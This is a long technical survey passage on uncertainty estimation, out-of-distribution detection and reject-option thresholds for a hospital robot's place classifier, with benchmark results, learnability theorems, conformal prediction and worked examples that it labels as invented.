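An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The standard entropy decomposition counts the disagreement between their predictions as epistemic uncertainty. Training takes the most time. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Hofman and colleagues needed about 3 hours to train a single network and about 25 to train an ensemble.

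Versions that need less compute can lose the signal. Hofman and colleagues also trained ten last layers on top of one shared network. On CIFAR-10, this version separated familiar from very different images no better than chance, because last layers that use the same features rarely disagree. Performance also depends on the measure used. The full ensemble ranked images of house numbers as less familiar than CIFAR-10 photographs 94.8% of the time, but only 87.7% of the time with a measure that is zero whenever all the members predict the same top class.

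*Dropout sampling* imitates an ensemble with a single trained network. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, and leaving it on afterwards makes repeated passes on the same input give different predictions. The robot has to run the network many times for each decision, but if dropout affects only the last layer, the robot can compute the earlier layers just once.

Ensemble disagreement also has an upper limit. *Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) shows that an ensemble of M networks can express at most log M of epistemic uncertainty, or 2.3 bits for five networks. This limit does not constrain the hospital robot, because the entropy over two contexts cannot exceed 1 bit. The paper also describes a more serious problem for the robot, which is that all the networks may extrapolate confidently to the same wrong answer.

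### Distance and density

The second-to-last layer of a classifier turns each input into a list of numbers, its *features*, from which the last layer computes the logits. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far these features are from the average for the nearest context:

d²(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here f(x) is the list of features, μ_c is the average list for context c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. A difference of one metre therefore counts for much less in a feature that often varies by a metre than in one that hardly varies.

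The distance depends on what the classifier has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features for dogs overlapped those for cats, and the distance ranked dogs as less familiar only 53.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

A *density model* estimates how common each input is in the training data, and a *one-class model* learns only a boundary around those data. Neither needs context labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021) used methods from older research on outliers and reported better detection than the out-of-distribution techniques of the time.

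However, an input can be rare in training without coming from somewhere new. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect density model of the familiar values assigns the same density to −2 and 2, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar value at random, ranking them by this density identifies the unfamiliar one about 86% of the time. Treating the larger value as unfamiliar is right about 92% of the time, but choosing that rule requires knowing where the unfamiliar values lie.

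Density also depends on the measurement scale. If engineers record laser distances on a logarithmic scale instead of in metres, the same scans can rank differently by density.

### An ensemble and a distance that disagree

Suppose the hospital robot's classifier uses two features of each scan: the width between the walls and the number of small separate objects, such as legs. The figures below are invented.

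| | Width (m) | Small objects |
|---|---|---|
| Average corridor scan | 2 | 1 |
| Average hall scan | 8 | 1 |
| Standard deviation in either context | 0.5 | 1 |
| Crowded landing | 2.5 | 9 |

In the training data, corridors and halls contain equally many small objects, so all five classifiers learn to tell them apart by width. On the landing, they give "corridor" probabilities of 97%, 98%, 98%, 98% and 99%. The entropy of the average prediction is 0.141 bits and the average entropy is 0.140 bits. This leaves about 0.002 bits of epistemic uncertainty, so the ensemble gives no reason to fall back to the default behaviour.

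If the features vary independently, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the corridor average is (0.5/0.5)² + (8/1)² = 65. The distance to the hall average is even larger. About 99% of corridor scans would have a squared distance below 9.2, so the landing is clearly unfamiliar by this measure.

The distance detects the landing only because the features include the number of objects. That number doesn't help distinguish corridors from halls, so a trained network might well drop it. The squared distance would then be 1, and neither signal would detect the landing.

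Keeping many features can hide a large deviation in one of them. For normally distributed features, the squared distance of a familiar scan has a mean of d, the number of features, and a standard deviation of √(2d). With 512 features, that is 512 ± 32. If 511 features of the landing are ordinary and one is eight standard deviations out, the landing's squared distance is only about two standard deviations above the mean, so the landing no longer stands out clearly. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers. Keeping only the most relevant combinations of features improved detection of unfamiliar images by more than 10 percentage points on average, but finding those combinations required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one set made detection of others worse.

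### The probly benchmark

Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods on two tasks. In *selective prediction*, the classifier may reject the familiar images it is least sure of, and the score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over all rejection rates. In out-of-distribution detection, the score is again AUROC. The "near" images show new classes that resemble the familiar ones, and the "far" images show textures, plants and animals. The table gives results for ResNet50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, averaged over three runs.

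| Method | Selective prediction | Near detection | Far detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 92.7% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Same, with temperature scaling | 91.4% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| Dropout sampling | 92.1% | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| Feature density | 92.8% | 68.1% | 79.8% |
| Ensemble | 93.5% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| Credal wrapper | 93.0% | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| Evidential network | 90.7% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
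| Posterior network | 87.9% | 54.7% | 56.4% |

The single network was nearly as good as an ensemble of ten at catching mistakes on familiar images. An engineer who worries mainly about the network confusing a corridor with a hall would therefore gain little from an ensemble.

Ensembles gave a clearer advantage on far images. The credal wrapper improved on the ensemble without further training. It used the same ten networks, but turned their predictions into a range of probabilities for each class and measured how much the entropy could vary within those ranges. Three of the other five credal methods did almost as well on far images, but two did worse than the single network, including one designed for efficiency, which scored 67.8%. Even the credal wrapper ranked about one pair in six in the wrong order.

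Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant, achieved more than half of the ensemble's gain on far images with almost no extra computation. It could not do the same for the hospital robot because, with two contexts, the highest probability and the entropy both depend only on the gap between the two logits. Dividing every gap by the same constant does not change how inputs rank by confidence.

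The evidential methods were among the worst at both tasks, which fits the finding that their losses make networks learn an artificial amount of evidence. The set-up may explain some of the deficit. The evidential network computed its evidence with an exponential function, the variant that did worst on CIFAR-100 in Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki's tests. All the networks also started from weights produced by ordinary training, which may have favoured methods close to it. On CIFAR-10, where the networks were trained from scratch, the gap on far images was smaller, with the evidential network scoring 89.0% and the single network 91.2%. The evidential score varied by about two points between runs.

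The benchmark also tested whether uncertainty can guide the collection of new data. Each method repeatedly chose which CIFAR-10 images to label next. An ordinary network that received randomly chosen images averaged 79.4% accuracy over the rounds, while an evidential network that chose images by its own uncertainty averaged 62.2%. Part of this difference may come from evidential training on small data sets rather than the choice of images, but the result still suggests that u may be a poor guide for engineers deciding where to record more drives.

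### Feature distances and tight clusters

The feature-density method in the table fits a normal distribution to each class's features, much as the Mahalanobis distance does. It beat the single network on far images but did much worse on near ones, whose new classes are likely to share features with familiar classes.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports much better results for feature distances on CIFAR-10. It uses features from a late layer and from an early layer, whose features respond to texture. A small additional network then combines the Mahalanobis distance with two other scores. The method's average AUROC was 94.8%, compared with 88.3% for an ensemble of five networks.

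The comparison gives the new method an advantage. Its additional network trained on 5,000 pictures of house numbers, and one of the three test sets consisted of other pictures from the same collection. The ensemble had no such examples to train on.

Another of Ray's results is less open to this objection, because both versions used the additional network. Adding a training term that pulls each class's features into a tight cluster improved classification but reduced detection from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray attributes the drop to tight clusters removing the variation that the distance relies on. The drop is small, but it suggests that engineers should not choose a context classifier for accuracy alone if they also plan to use its features to detect unfamiliar places.

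### Six methods on simple data

A small robot's inputs are very different from photographs. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) used simulated points in a plane, drawn from two overlapping classes whose true probabilities were known everywhere. Most points lay within 20 or 30 units of the centre. The researchers trained six methods on 250 to 10,000 points, then tested them on points 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units from the centre.

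All six methods were reasonably well calibrated near the training data. Far from the data, dropout sampling and two kinds of ensemble gave uncertainties of almost zero, however many training points they had. The evidential network's uncertainty was also close to zero in most of these tests. On familiar points, its uncertainty rose as the training set grew, although epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data.

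The two methods without neural networks, a Gaussian process and a mixture model, gave higher uncertainty far from the data. The Gaussian process bases each prediction on similarity to training points, and the mixture model estimates the density of each class. Neither was fully reliable. In a further test with two identical classes, only the mixture model gave high uncertainty far from the data. Such methods are also hard to scale to inputs with many dimensions.

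The failure in the landing example occurred in this experiment, where every network extrapolated in the same direction. In one of the two data sets, however, almost all distant points did belong to the class the networks confidently predicted. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their three data sets and chosen methods.

### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot fix such failures, because each signal measures something other than whether the input comes from a different distribution. Logits indicate whether the classifier is unsure which known label fits, feature distances indicate whether the input produces unusual features, and density models indicate how common the input is in the training data. These signals often still identify inputs from a different distribution, but nothing in the training ensures that they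 do.

Li and colleagues estimated how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, though real detectors can't train on the unfamiliar ones. The classifier still had an error of over 5% on difficult new classes when it used features from one of the largest image networks, pretrained on images from across the internet. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might do better. The best practical signal did worse than the linear classifier at every network size.

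They also object to epistemic uncertainty as a signal. Unlimited familiar data would remove all uncertainty about a model's parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty would vanish even on unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment, detection got worse as the training set grew. However, they varied only a linear last layer, whose parameters can be determined with enough data. Whole networks are less constrained away from the training data, so the predictions of an ensemble of them might still differ there.

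Training a model to give every class equal probability on unfamiliar examples improved detection of most new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions. A robot trained this way might stop recognising corridors after someone moved the furniture. Li and colleagues therefore recommend deciding first whether a system should detect a change or cope with it.

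Aldomà and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis and propose keeping the uncertainty about labels while adding a separate *domain uncertainty*, based on a model of how likely the input itself is. When they tested five networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher for the house numbers. This seems to contradict the AUROC of 94.8% that Hofman and colleagues report for an ensemble on the same two data sets. The results probably differ because Aldomà and colleagues examined images with similar total uncertainty, where the house numbers were mixed with many difficult photographs, while AUROC compares all the images.

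Li and colleagues' objection to density models applies to the remedy. When they deliberately made a density model of image features fit the familiar images less well, it became better at detecting unfamiliar ones. A separate signal of whether the input is unfamiliar would still help with the landing in the worked example, where the ensemble gave no warning.

A signal that measures something other than whether a situation differs from the training data can still be useful if the two are usually correlated, and most of the methods in the probly table did much better than chance on the benchmarks. But the argument does imply that such a signal's success in one kind of setting isn't enough reason to trust it in another.

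### When detection is possible

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when any detection method could succeed. It calls detection *learnable* if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error given enough of it. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration, and for any share of unfamiliar inputs.

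They prove that, under mild conditions, this is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose 20% of corridor scans are indistinguishable from half of all landing scans, and landings make up a share α of the robot's surroundings. Accepting these ambiguous scans causes errors in 0.5α of cases, while rejecting them causes errors in 0.2(1 − α), so accepting is better only if α is below about 29%. Neither α nor the share of landing scans that are ambiguous can be estimated from corridor recordings, so collecting more recordings of corridors cannot settle the choice.

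Removing the overlap is not enough, because any finite set of training scans leaves gaps, and the data do not determine whether a gap belongs to the familiar region or to something new. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is still impossible in this case for models of limited capacity when there are infinitely many possible inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the result to models of any capacity, disproving a conjecture from the earlier work.

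The algorithm can detect unfamiliar scans if a gap of at least a known size τ separates them from familiar ones. It can then accept every scan within τ of a training scan and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar scan, and it rejects familiar scans less often as the training scans fill the familiar region.

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of success. In the weaker kind, the algorithm eventually has enough data, but the amount depends on the building. In the stronger kind, engineers can calculate in advance how many scans will be enough.

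| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Enough data eventually? | Number known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Gap of at least τ | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one distribution has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
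| The same, with a continuous familiar distribution | Yes | No |

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to satisfy helpful conditions, such as a gap.

Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable if there is no overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the network is large enough. Every digital sensor has a finite number of possible readings, but a scan of 720 distances with 1,000 possible readings each allows 10^2160 different scans, and no recording could cover a noticeable share of them.

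*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory from accept-or-reject decisions to rankings, which AUROC measures. Rankings do not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can still make success impossible. If landings resemble one group of corridor scans and loading docks resemble another, the best ranking for landings differs from the best one for loading docks. The paper concludes that no single detection algorithm will work everywhere.

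### What carries over to laser scans

None of these experiments used laser scans, so the rankings of methods may not hold for a small context classifier. The benchmark networks were trained to distinguish 10 or 1,000 classes of photographs. A classifier with only two or four contexts can tell them apart using less varied features, which could make feature distances a weaker signal than they were on photographs. The closest example of this problem is Li and colleagues' three-class network, which could not separate dogs from cats.

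A laser that scans in one horizontal plane cannot detect stairs going down. An empty landing with a wall on each side may therefore produce the same scan as a corridor, and by the result on overlap, no signal computed from that scan can separate them. To tell them apart, the robot would need another sensor or its position on a map.

Networks that classify by wall width will also agree with each other on a landing as wide as a corridor, whatever kind of data they trained on. It is less clear how often this would happen, because the distant points in Grefsrud and colleagues' experiment lay far outside the range of the training data, whereas laser distances cannot exceed the sensor's maximum range. An ensemble of laser classifiers might therefore disagree more often than the networks in that experiment did.

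Cost matters less for such a classifier, because ten copies of a small network may be affordable on newer hardware.

The small scale also makes it practical to compare scans directly, without learned features. Fang and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds in the long run if there is a gap, the possible inputs are bounded, as laser readings are, and the known classes are learnable. Comparing a new scan with 20,000 stored ones takes about 14 million subtractions, which is little for a modern processor. However, turning the robot by ten degrees in the same corridor changes many of the 720 distances, so a direct comparison could reject familiar places unless engineers first align the scans.

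Engineers could compare the signals by recording test scans in several kinds of places left out of training, such as stairwells, loading docks and lifts. The test scans of familiar places should come from different drives than the training scans, because neighbouring scans from one drive are nearly identical and would make every signal look better than it is.

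## How should the confidence threshold be set, and what does it guarantee?

The right threshold depends on how much harm missed and needless fallbacks do. Suppose the corridor settings save the hospital robot 20 seconds over the default in places they suit, but elsewhere the robot gets stuck and loses 180 seconds.

### The break-even rule

Let G be the gain from using the learned behaviour where it suits the situation, L the loss where it does not, and p the probability that it suits. On average, using it instead of the default gains

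pG − (1 − p)L,

which is positive when

p > L / (G + L).

For the hospital robot, p must exceed 180/200 = 0.9. At p = 0.95, the corridor settings save 10 seconds on average, and at p = 0.8 they lose 20 seconds.

| Gain if it suits (s) | Loss if it does not (s) | Use it when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 180 | 20 | 0.10 |

APPLI's threshold of 0.8 would thus be right if a wrong choice lost four times as much as a right one gained, and if its confidence were a good estimate of p. The last row describes a narrow gap where the default gets stuck, so the robot should try the learned settings even if they will probably fail.

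"Suits" means that the learned behaviour does better than the default, which takes more than a correct label. Suppose the classifier's softmax probability for corridor is 98%, but there is a 10% chance that the place is of a kind nobody drove through, where the corridor settings would do worse than the default. Then p is at most 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.88, and the robot should fall back to the default.

The formula uses p but not the amount of evidence behind it. Dirichlet parameters of (1, 1) and (51, 51) both give a p of 50%, so they lead to the same decision unless the lack of evidence in the first case suggests that neither context fits. The amount of evidence also matters if the robot can gather more information before it chooses.

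*Not all Mistakes are Equal* (Sensoy, Saleki and colleagues, 2020) proposes building the severity of each mistake into the evidential formula instead. Each class normally starts with a count of 1, but here classes that are less risky to choose get more of the starting total. If wrongly choosing hall settings is the more dangerous mistake, for example, corridor might start at 1.6 and hall at 0.4. Evidence of 4 for hall then gives hall a probability of 73% instead of 83%, while evidence of 50 gives it 97% instead of 98%. The adjustment has the most effect when evidence is scarce, which is sensible, but the paper reports no experiments.

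### Chow's reject option

The break-even rule is a form of a result that Chow published in 1957 and developed in 1970. Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that Chow's model assigns a loss of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong one and a fixed value c to rejecting the input. The policy with the lowest expected loss accepts the most probable class only if its probability is above a threshold, which is 1 − c in the two-class case.

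We can put the robot's problem in these terms by adding G to the cost of every outcome and dividing the result by G + L. Correct use then costs 0, wrong use costs 1 and falling back costs c = G / (G + L). For the hospital robot, c is 0.1, so 1 − c is again 0.9.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need an exact probability. When c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. Engineers can therefore focus their test drives on situations where p is near the threshold.

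Errors in probability estimates matter near the threshold. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that Chow's rule performs badly when these estimates contain significant errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues likewise note in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that a single threshold assumes equally good calibration everywhere. However, each separate threshold needs its own test data.

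### Reading a threshold off test results

Suppose the engineers run both the robot's learned behaviour and its default from each of 1,000 test positions. They can then compare thresholds directly. The figures are invented.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong uses | Selective risk | Total time saved (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 15 | 3.0% | 7,000 |
| 0.90 | 70% | 31 | 4.4% | 7,800 |
| 0.80 | 85% | 61 | 7.2% | 4,800 |
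| None | 100% | 136 | 13.6% | −7,200 |

*Selective risk* is the share of accepted cases that go wrong, and a *risk–coverage curve* plots this share against coverage. Always using the learned behaviour would be worse than always using the default, even though the learned behaviour suits 86% of the positions.

A threshold can satisfy a limit on selective risk and still violate the break-even rule. At a threshold of 0.80, the selective risk is 7.2%, below the 10% at which the robot breaks even, yet this threshold saves 3,000 seconds less than 0.90. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 adds 150 positions, of which 30 (20%) go wrong, but the average risk stays low because it includes the many easy positions above 0.90. Most of the guarantees below concern averages of this kind.

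A related curve plots errors against rejections. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts Chow's finding that this curve's slope equals the rejection threshold, which here is c. At the robot's break-even point, ten more fallbacks prevent one wrong use. The nine needless fallbacks waste 9 × 20 = 180 seconds, which equals the time the tenth saves.

Such curves can rank models differently from detection scores. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025), a study of fetal ultrasound, models trained to recognise the scanner were better at detecting unfamiliar images. But when the task was to name the anatomical plane and abstain if unsure, uncertainty estimates from models trained to name planes generally gave better results under changes in image quality.

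### From raw confidence to a probability

Suppose that, in another building, the learned settings work only 80% of the time at positions with a confidence of 0.90 to 0.95. A robot that uses its confidence as p will choose the learned settings there and lose an average of 20 seconds each time. Softmax probabilities are often too high in this way, and the evidential measure 1 − u is not a probability of success.

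The remedy is to label each test position by which behaviour did better there, and then fit a function from confidence to the frequency of success. Rabanser describes two common choices. Platt scaling fits the constants a and b in

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−as − b)),

where s is the raw score. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never goes down as the score rises.

Neither method can fix a bad ranking. Rabanser divides the gap between a real risk–coverage curve and a perfect one into five parts: noise in the labels, the model's limited accuracy, ranking errors, sampling error, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. Calibration that preserves the order of the scores does not change the ranking errors. If the wet corridor has higher confidence than the dry one before such calibration, it will not have lower confidence afterwards.

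Engineers need calibration when G and L change from place to place, because the break-even point then changes too. If G and L are fixed, calibration is not strictly necessary, since engineers can take the best raw threshold from a table like the one above.

Test data also limit how precisely anyone can locate that point. If the learned settings did better at 184 of 200 positions, the estimate of p is 0.92, with a 95% interval from about 0.88 to 0.96, so p could still be below 0.9. Higher stakes require much more data. If a wrong choice wasted 20,000 seconds, p would have to exceed 0.999, and establishing that with 90% confidence would take about 2,300 test positions without a failure.

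### Decisions over time

The robot chooses again with every scan, so even a small error rate per decision can cause frequent switching. If an unfamiliarity detector's threshold accepts 95% of familiar scans, the other 5% produce about 15 false alarms a minute at five scans a second.

The robot could instead fall back only after three consecutive alarms. If errors on successive scans are independent, the chance that three given scans all raise false alarms is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. But successive scans show almost the same walls, so their errors are probably correlated. If they are fully correlated, so that a corridor triggers an alarm on every scan or on none, the chance stays at 5%. If they are partly correlated, the chance depends on how likely one false alarm is to follow another.

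| Chance that a false alarm follows a false alarm | Chance of three in a row |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.0125% |
| 50% | 1.25% |
| 90% | 4.05% |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 5% |

Waiting for three alarms in a row also delays correct fallbacks. If each scan of the landing independently raises an alarm with probability q, the average wait is (1 − q³) / (q³(1 − q)) scans. The last column gives the extra distance a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers because of the rule.

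| Chance of an alarm per scan (q) | Wait for one alarm (scans) | Wait for three in a row (scans) | Extra distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 9.1 | 2.2 |

Two metres may be the whole depth of the landing. A majority vote, like the one APPLI used, is less affected by an occasional missed scan. With five scans and independent errors, false alarms produce a majority 0.12% of the time. A landing that triggers 80% of scans produces a majority 94% of the time once the window is full.

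Independent samples take time to collect. In *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, Baumann and Schön (2024) measured a balancing pendulum 200 times a second but kept only every 50th sample, because samples closer together were too strongly related. Three samples therefore spanned half a second instead of a hundredth of a second. The same caution applies to calibration, where 200 scans from one corridor provide much less information than scans from 200 separate test positions.

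Another approach sets the false-alarm rate for a whole period of use. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, monitor language models that choose among fixed options, such as destinations for a support ticket. They simulated streams of decisions with no shift and set each alarm so that at most 5% of the streams triggered it. One of their detectors, CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time, so a weak but persistent signal can trigger an alarm. If a stream were one delivery, a robot making 100 deliveries a day would have up to five false alarms a day from each detector. That calculation holds only if decisions within the simulated streams are as strongly correlated as those within real drives.

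### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a confidence into a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes the standard way to use it for abstention, which works as follows for a context classifier:

1. Take n labelled scans that the classifier did not train on. For each, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct context.
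2. Sort the scores and take the one at rank (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up, as the limit.
3. For a new scan, list every context whose score is within the limit.
4. Use the learned behaviour if the list contains exactly one context, and otherwise fall back.

With 99 scans and ε = 0.1, the limit is the 90th score. The list then contains the correct context at least 90% of the time, however poor the classifier is. This guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the old and new scans is equally probable. The new scan's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and in 90 of them it falls within the limit.

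Papers on the method call this 90% "coverage", but the table of test results uses that word for a different quantity, so *inclusion rate* is a better name here.

The inclusion rate is not the accuracy of the accepted cases either. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the error rate among accepted cases for two classes. An empty list always counts as an error and a list of both classes never does, so

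error among accepted cases = (ε − P(empty)) / P(one class).

Suppose ε is 10%, no lists are empty, and half of them contain both contexts. The robot uses a learned behaviour in the other half, and 20% of those uses have the wrong context. With a break-even point of 0.9, the robot would lose time on average despite its 90% guarantee. The formula is exact when the method updates after every case, but engineers must correct it if they calibrate once with limited data.

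Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret an empty list as a sign of novelty and a list of both classes as a sign of ambiguity. That interpretation depends on the score. With two softmax probabilities and a limit of 0.35, a context needs at least 65% to be on the list, so a scan with an even split gives an empty list even though it is ambiguous rather than new. The landing gets 98% for corridor, so its list contains only corridor, and the robot accepts it.

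Saeed and colleagues use a different method, Learn-then-Test, which limits selective risk directly. They order candidate thresholds from strict to permissive and test each on labelled data. A threshold passes if the upper confidence limit on its selective risk is below the target, and testing stops at the first failure. With a 10% risk target and 90% confidence, a threshold passes if it accepts 22 cases with no errors, or 38 with one error.

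*Conformal risk control* extends the idea to other losses. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that the method keeps the average of a bounded loss below a chosen level, provided that the loss only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. The rate of missed fallbacks meets this condition, but total time saved does not, since it rose from 4,800 to 7,800 seconds and then fell to 7,000 in the table of test results. Engineers can therefore use the method to limit missed fallbacks, but not directly to guarantee the best trade-off.

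### What shift does to these guarantees

Conformal prediction, Learn-then-Test and conformal risk control all assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. A scan from a landing is not exchangeable with corridor scans, so nothing constrains where its score ranks among theirs. The problem is worse for a place outside the known contexts, because no list of those contexts can contain the right label.

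*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) measured the loss on seven data sets. Before any shift, the inclusion rate was about 90%. Adding random noise of one standard deviation to every feature cut the classifier's accuracy to 50.2%. With a score based on ordinary class probabilities, the inclusion rate fell to 55.0%. The average list still had only 1.09 classes, so a system that accepted single-class lists would have had almost no warning of the drop.

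With a score based on Dempster–Shafer plausibility, the inclusion rate fell only to 77.3%, because the average list grew from 1.35 classes to 4.10. This rate is also below the guaranteed 90%, but a robot would fall back to its default behaviour for most of the longer lists. The advantage nearly disappeared under a milder shift, in which training used the lower half of one feature's range and testing used the upper half. Both scores then gave short lists, and their inclusion rates were 69.7% and 66.7%.

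Saeed and colleagues tested thresholds certified for a selective risk of 10% on 27 combinations of a shifted environment and a training run. If the certificates had remained valid, about three of the 27 would have exceeded 10% by chance.

| Confidence and rule | Tests above 10% risk |
|---|---|
| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 3–5 |
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 5–15 |
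| Conformal lists with one option | 9–14 |

The ranges cover different models. The learned score did surprisingly well, perhaps because its calibration data included two other shifts. Conformal lists were also at a disadvantage because they guarantee inclusion of the correct answer, not low selective risk. Saeed and colleagues state that these are only observed rates and that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

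One repair is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new situation. If the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not, weighting each case by the ratio of its density under the new inputs to its density under the old ones restores the inclusion rate. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation* tried this, and notes that the method needs accurate ratios and a weight for the new case. The paper fixed that weight at 1, so the formal guarantee did not apply. Weighting cannot help with the landing, because no calibration scan resembles it. Adaptive versions move the threshold after each error, so they need feedback on when errors occur.

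### Falling back where training data are scarce

Some guarantees survive a shift, but they require other assumptions. One option is to limit the learned behaviour in situations that are much more common in use than in training. *Open-Category Classification* credits Taylor with an approach for rejecting examples from distributions too far from the training one. A rule of this type follows from a worst-case argument.

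Let c(x) be the unknown loss from using the learned behaviour on input x. Tests have shown that this loss averages at most 1 over the training distribution. Falling back to the default behaviour always gives a loss of k. The robot uses the learned behaviour on x with probability π(x).

A low average over the training data allows a very high cost on inputs that are rare there. In the worst case, the whole cost falls on the inputs whose share has grown most. To keep the expected cost of using the learned behaviour below a limit d, whatever c(x) is, π(x) × p_use(x) must never exceed d × p_train(x). The most permissive rule is therefore

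π(x) = min(1, d × p_train(x) / p_use(x)).

The table applies it with d = 1.

| Place | Share of training | Expected share in use | Chance of using learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| Hall | 39% | 30% | 100% |
| Ramp | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Landing | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The robot falls back in 19% of places, so its expected cost is at most 1 + 0.19k. Engineers can choose d to minimise this bound.

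The rule requires a good forecast of where the robot will go. If the engineers expected ramps in 1% of places but the robot found them in 10%, it would use the learned behaviour on all of them, and the loss could be ten times the limit. Density estimates for laser scans are also unreliable, and a trivial difference can dominate them. For example, if the input includes the date, every new scan lies outside the training data and the robot always uses the default behaviour.

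The loss from using the learned behaviour on a given scan must also stay the same, but a wet floor can raise it without changing the densities. The argument also assumes that the inputs don't depend on which behaviour the robot chooses, although that choice affects which places it encounters next. Even if these conditions hold, the guarantee is only an average, and the robot still uses the learned settings on one ramp in ten.

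### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents Rejectron, an algorithm that uses an unlabelled batch of the new inputs instead of a forecast. An adversary may choose these inputs. Rejectron first trains an ordinary classifier, h. It then searches for another classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees on many of the new inputs. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with h on many of the remaining inputs.

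For the hospital robot, h might be "corridor if the walls are close". A rival could add the condition that there are fewer than five small objects. The two agree on every training scan but disagree on crowded landings. The training data cannot show which is right, so the algorithm rejects the landings.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new inputs that the algorithm accepts and misclassifies is at most 2ε, and it rejects at most a share ε of inputs from the training distribution, where

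ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

Here n is both the number of training examples and the number of new inputs, and d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. The limit on rejections applies to the training distribution. No such limit could hold for new inputs, because if they are all landings, the robot should reject them all.

Even for a very simple family (d = 10), with 20,000 scans and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.21, which allows errors on 42% of new inputs. Lowering that limit to 10% would take about 440,000 scans of each kind. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the square-root rate in this setting.

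Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, get a much better rate by using Chow's fixed cost of abstaining, α. Their algorithm chooses the rejections that minimise the worst-case loss over all classifiers that fit the training data. Its expected loss is at most

α × |P − Q| + 2d log₂(3n) / n,

where |P − Q| is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, from 0 for identical ones to 1 for ones that do not overlap. If 10% of new inputs are in places absent from training and the rest follow the training distribution, this distance is 0.1. With the hospital robot's cost of 0.1 and the same 20,000 scans, the bound is 0.010 + 0.016 = 0.026. On the robot's scale, where 1 stands for 200 seconds, that is about 5 seconds per decision.

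Both results rest on assumptions that a robot may not meet:

- **The right answer for each input never changes.** If "right" means which behaviour does better, a wet floor violates this. The scans look like those of a dry corridor, so the algorithm has no reason to reject them.
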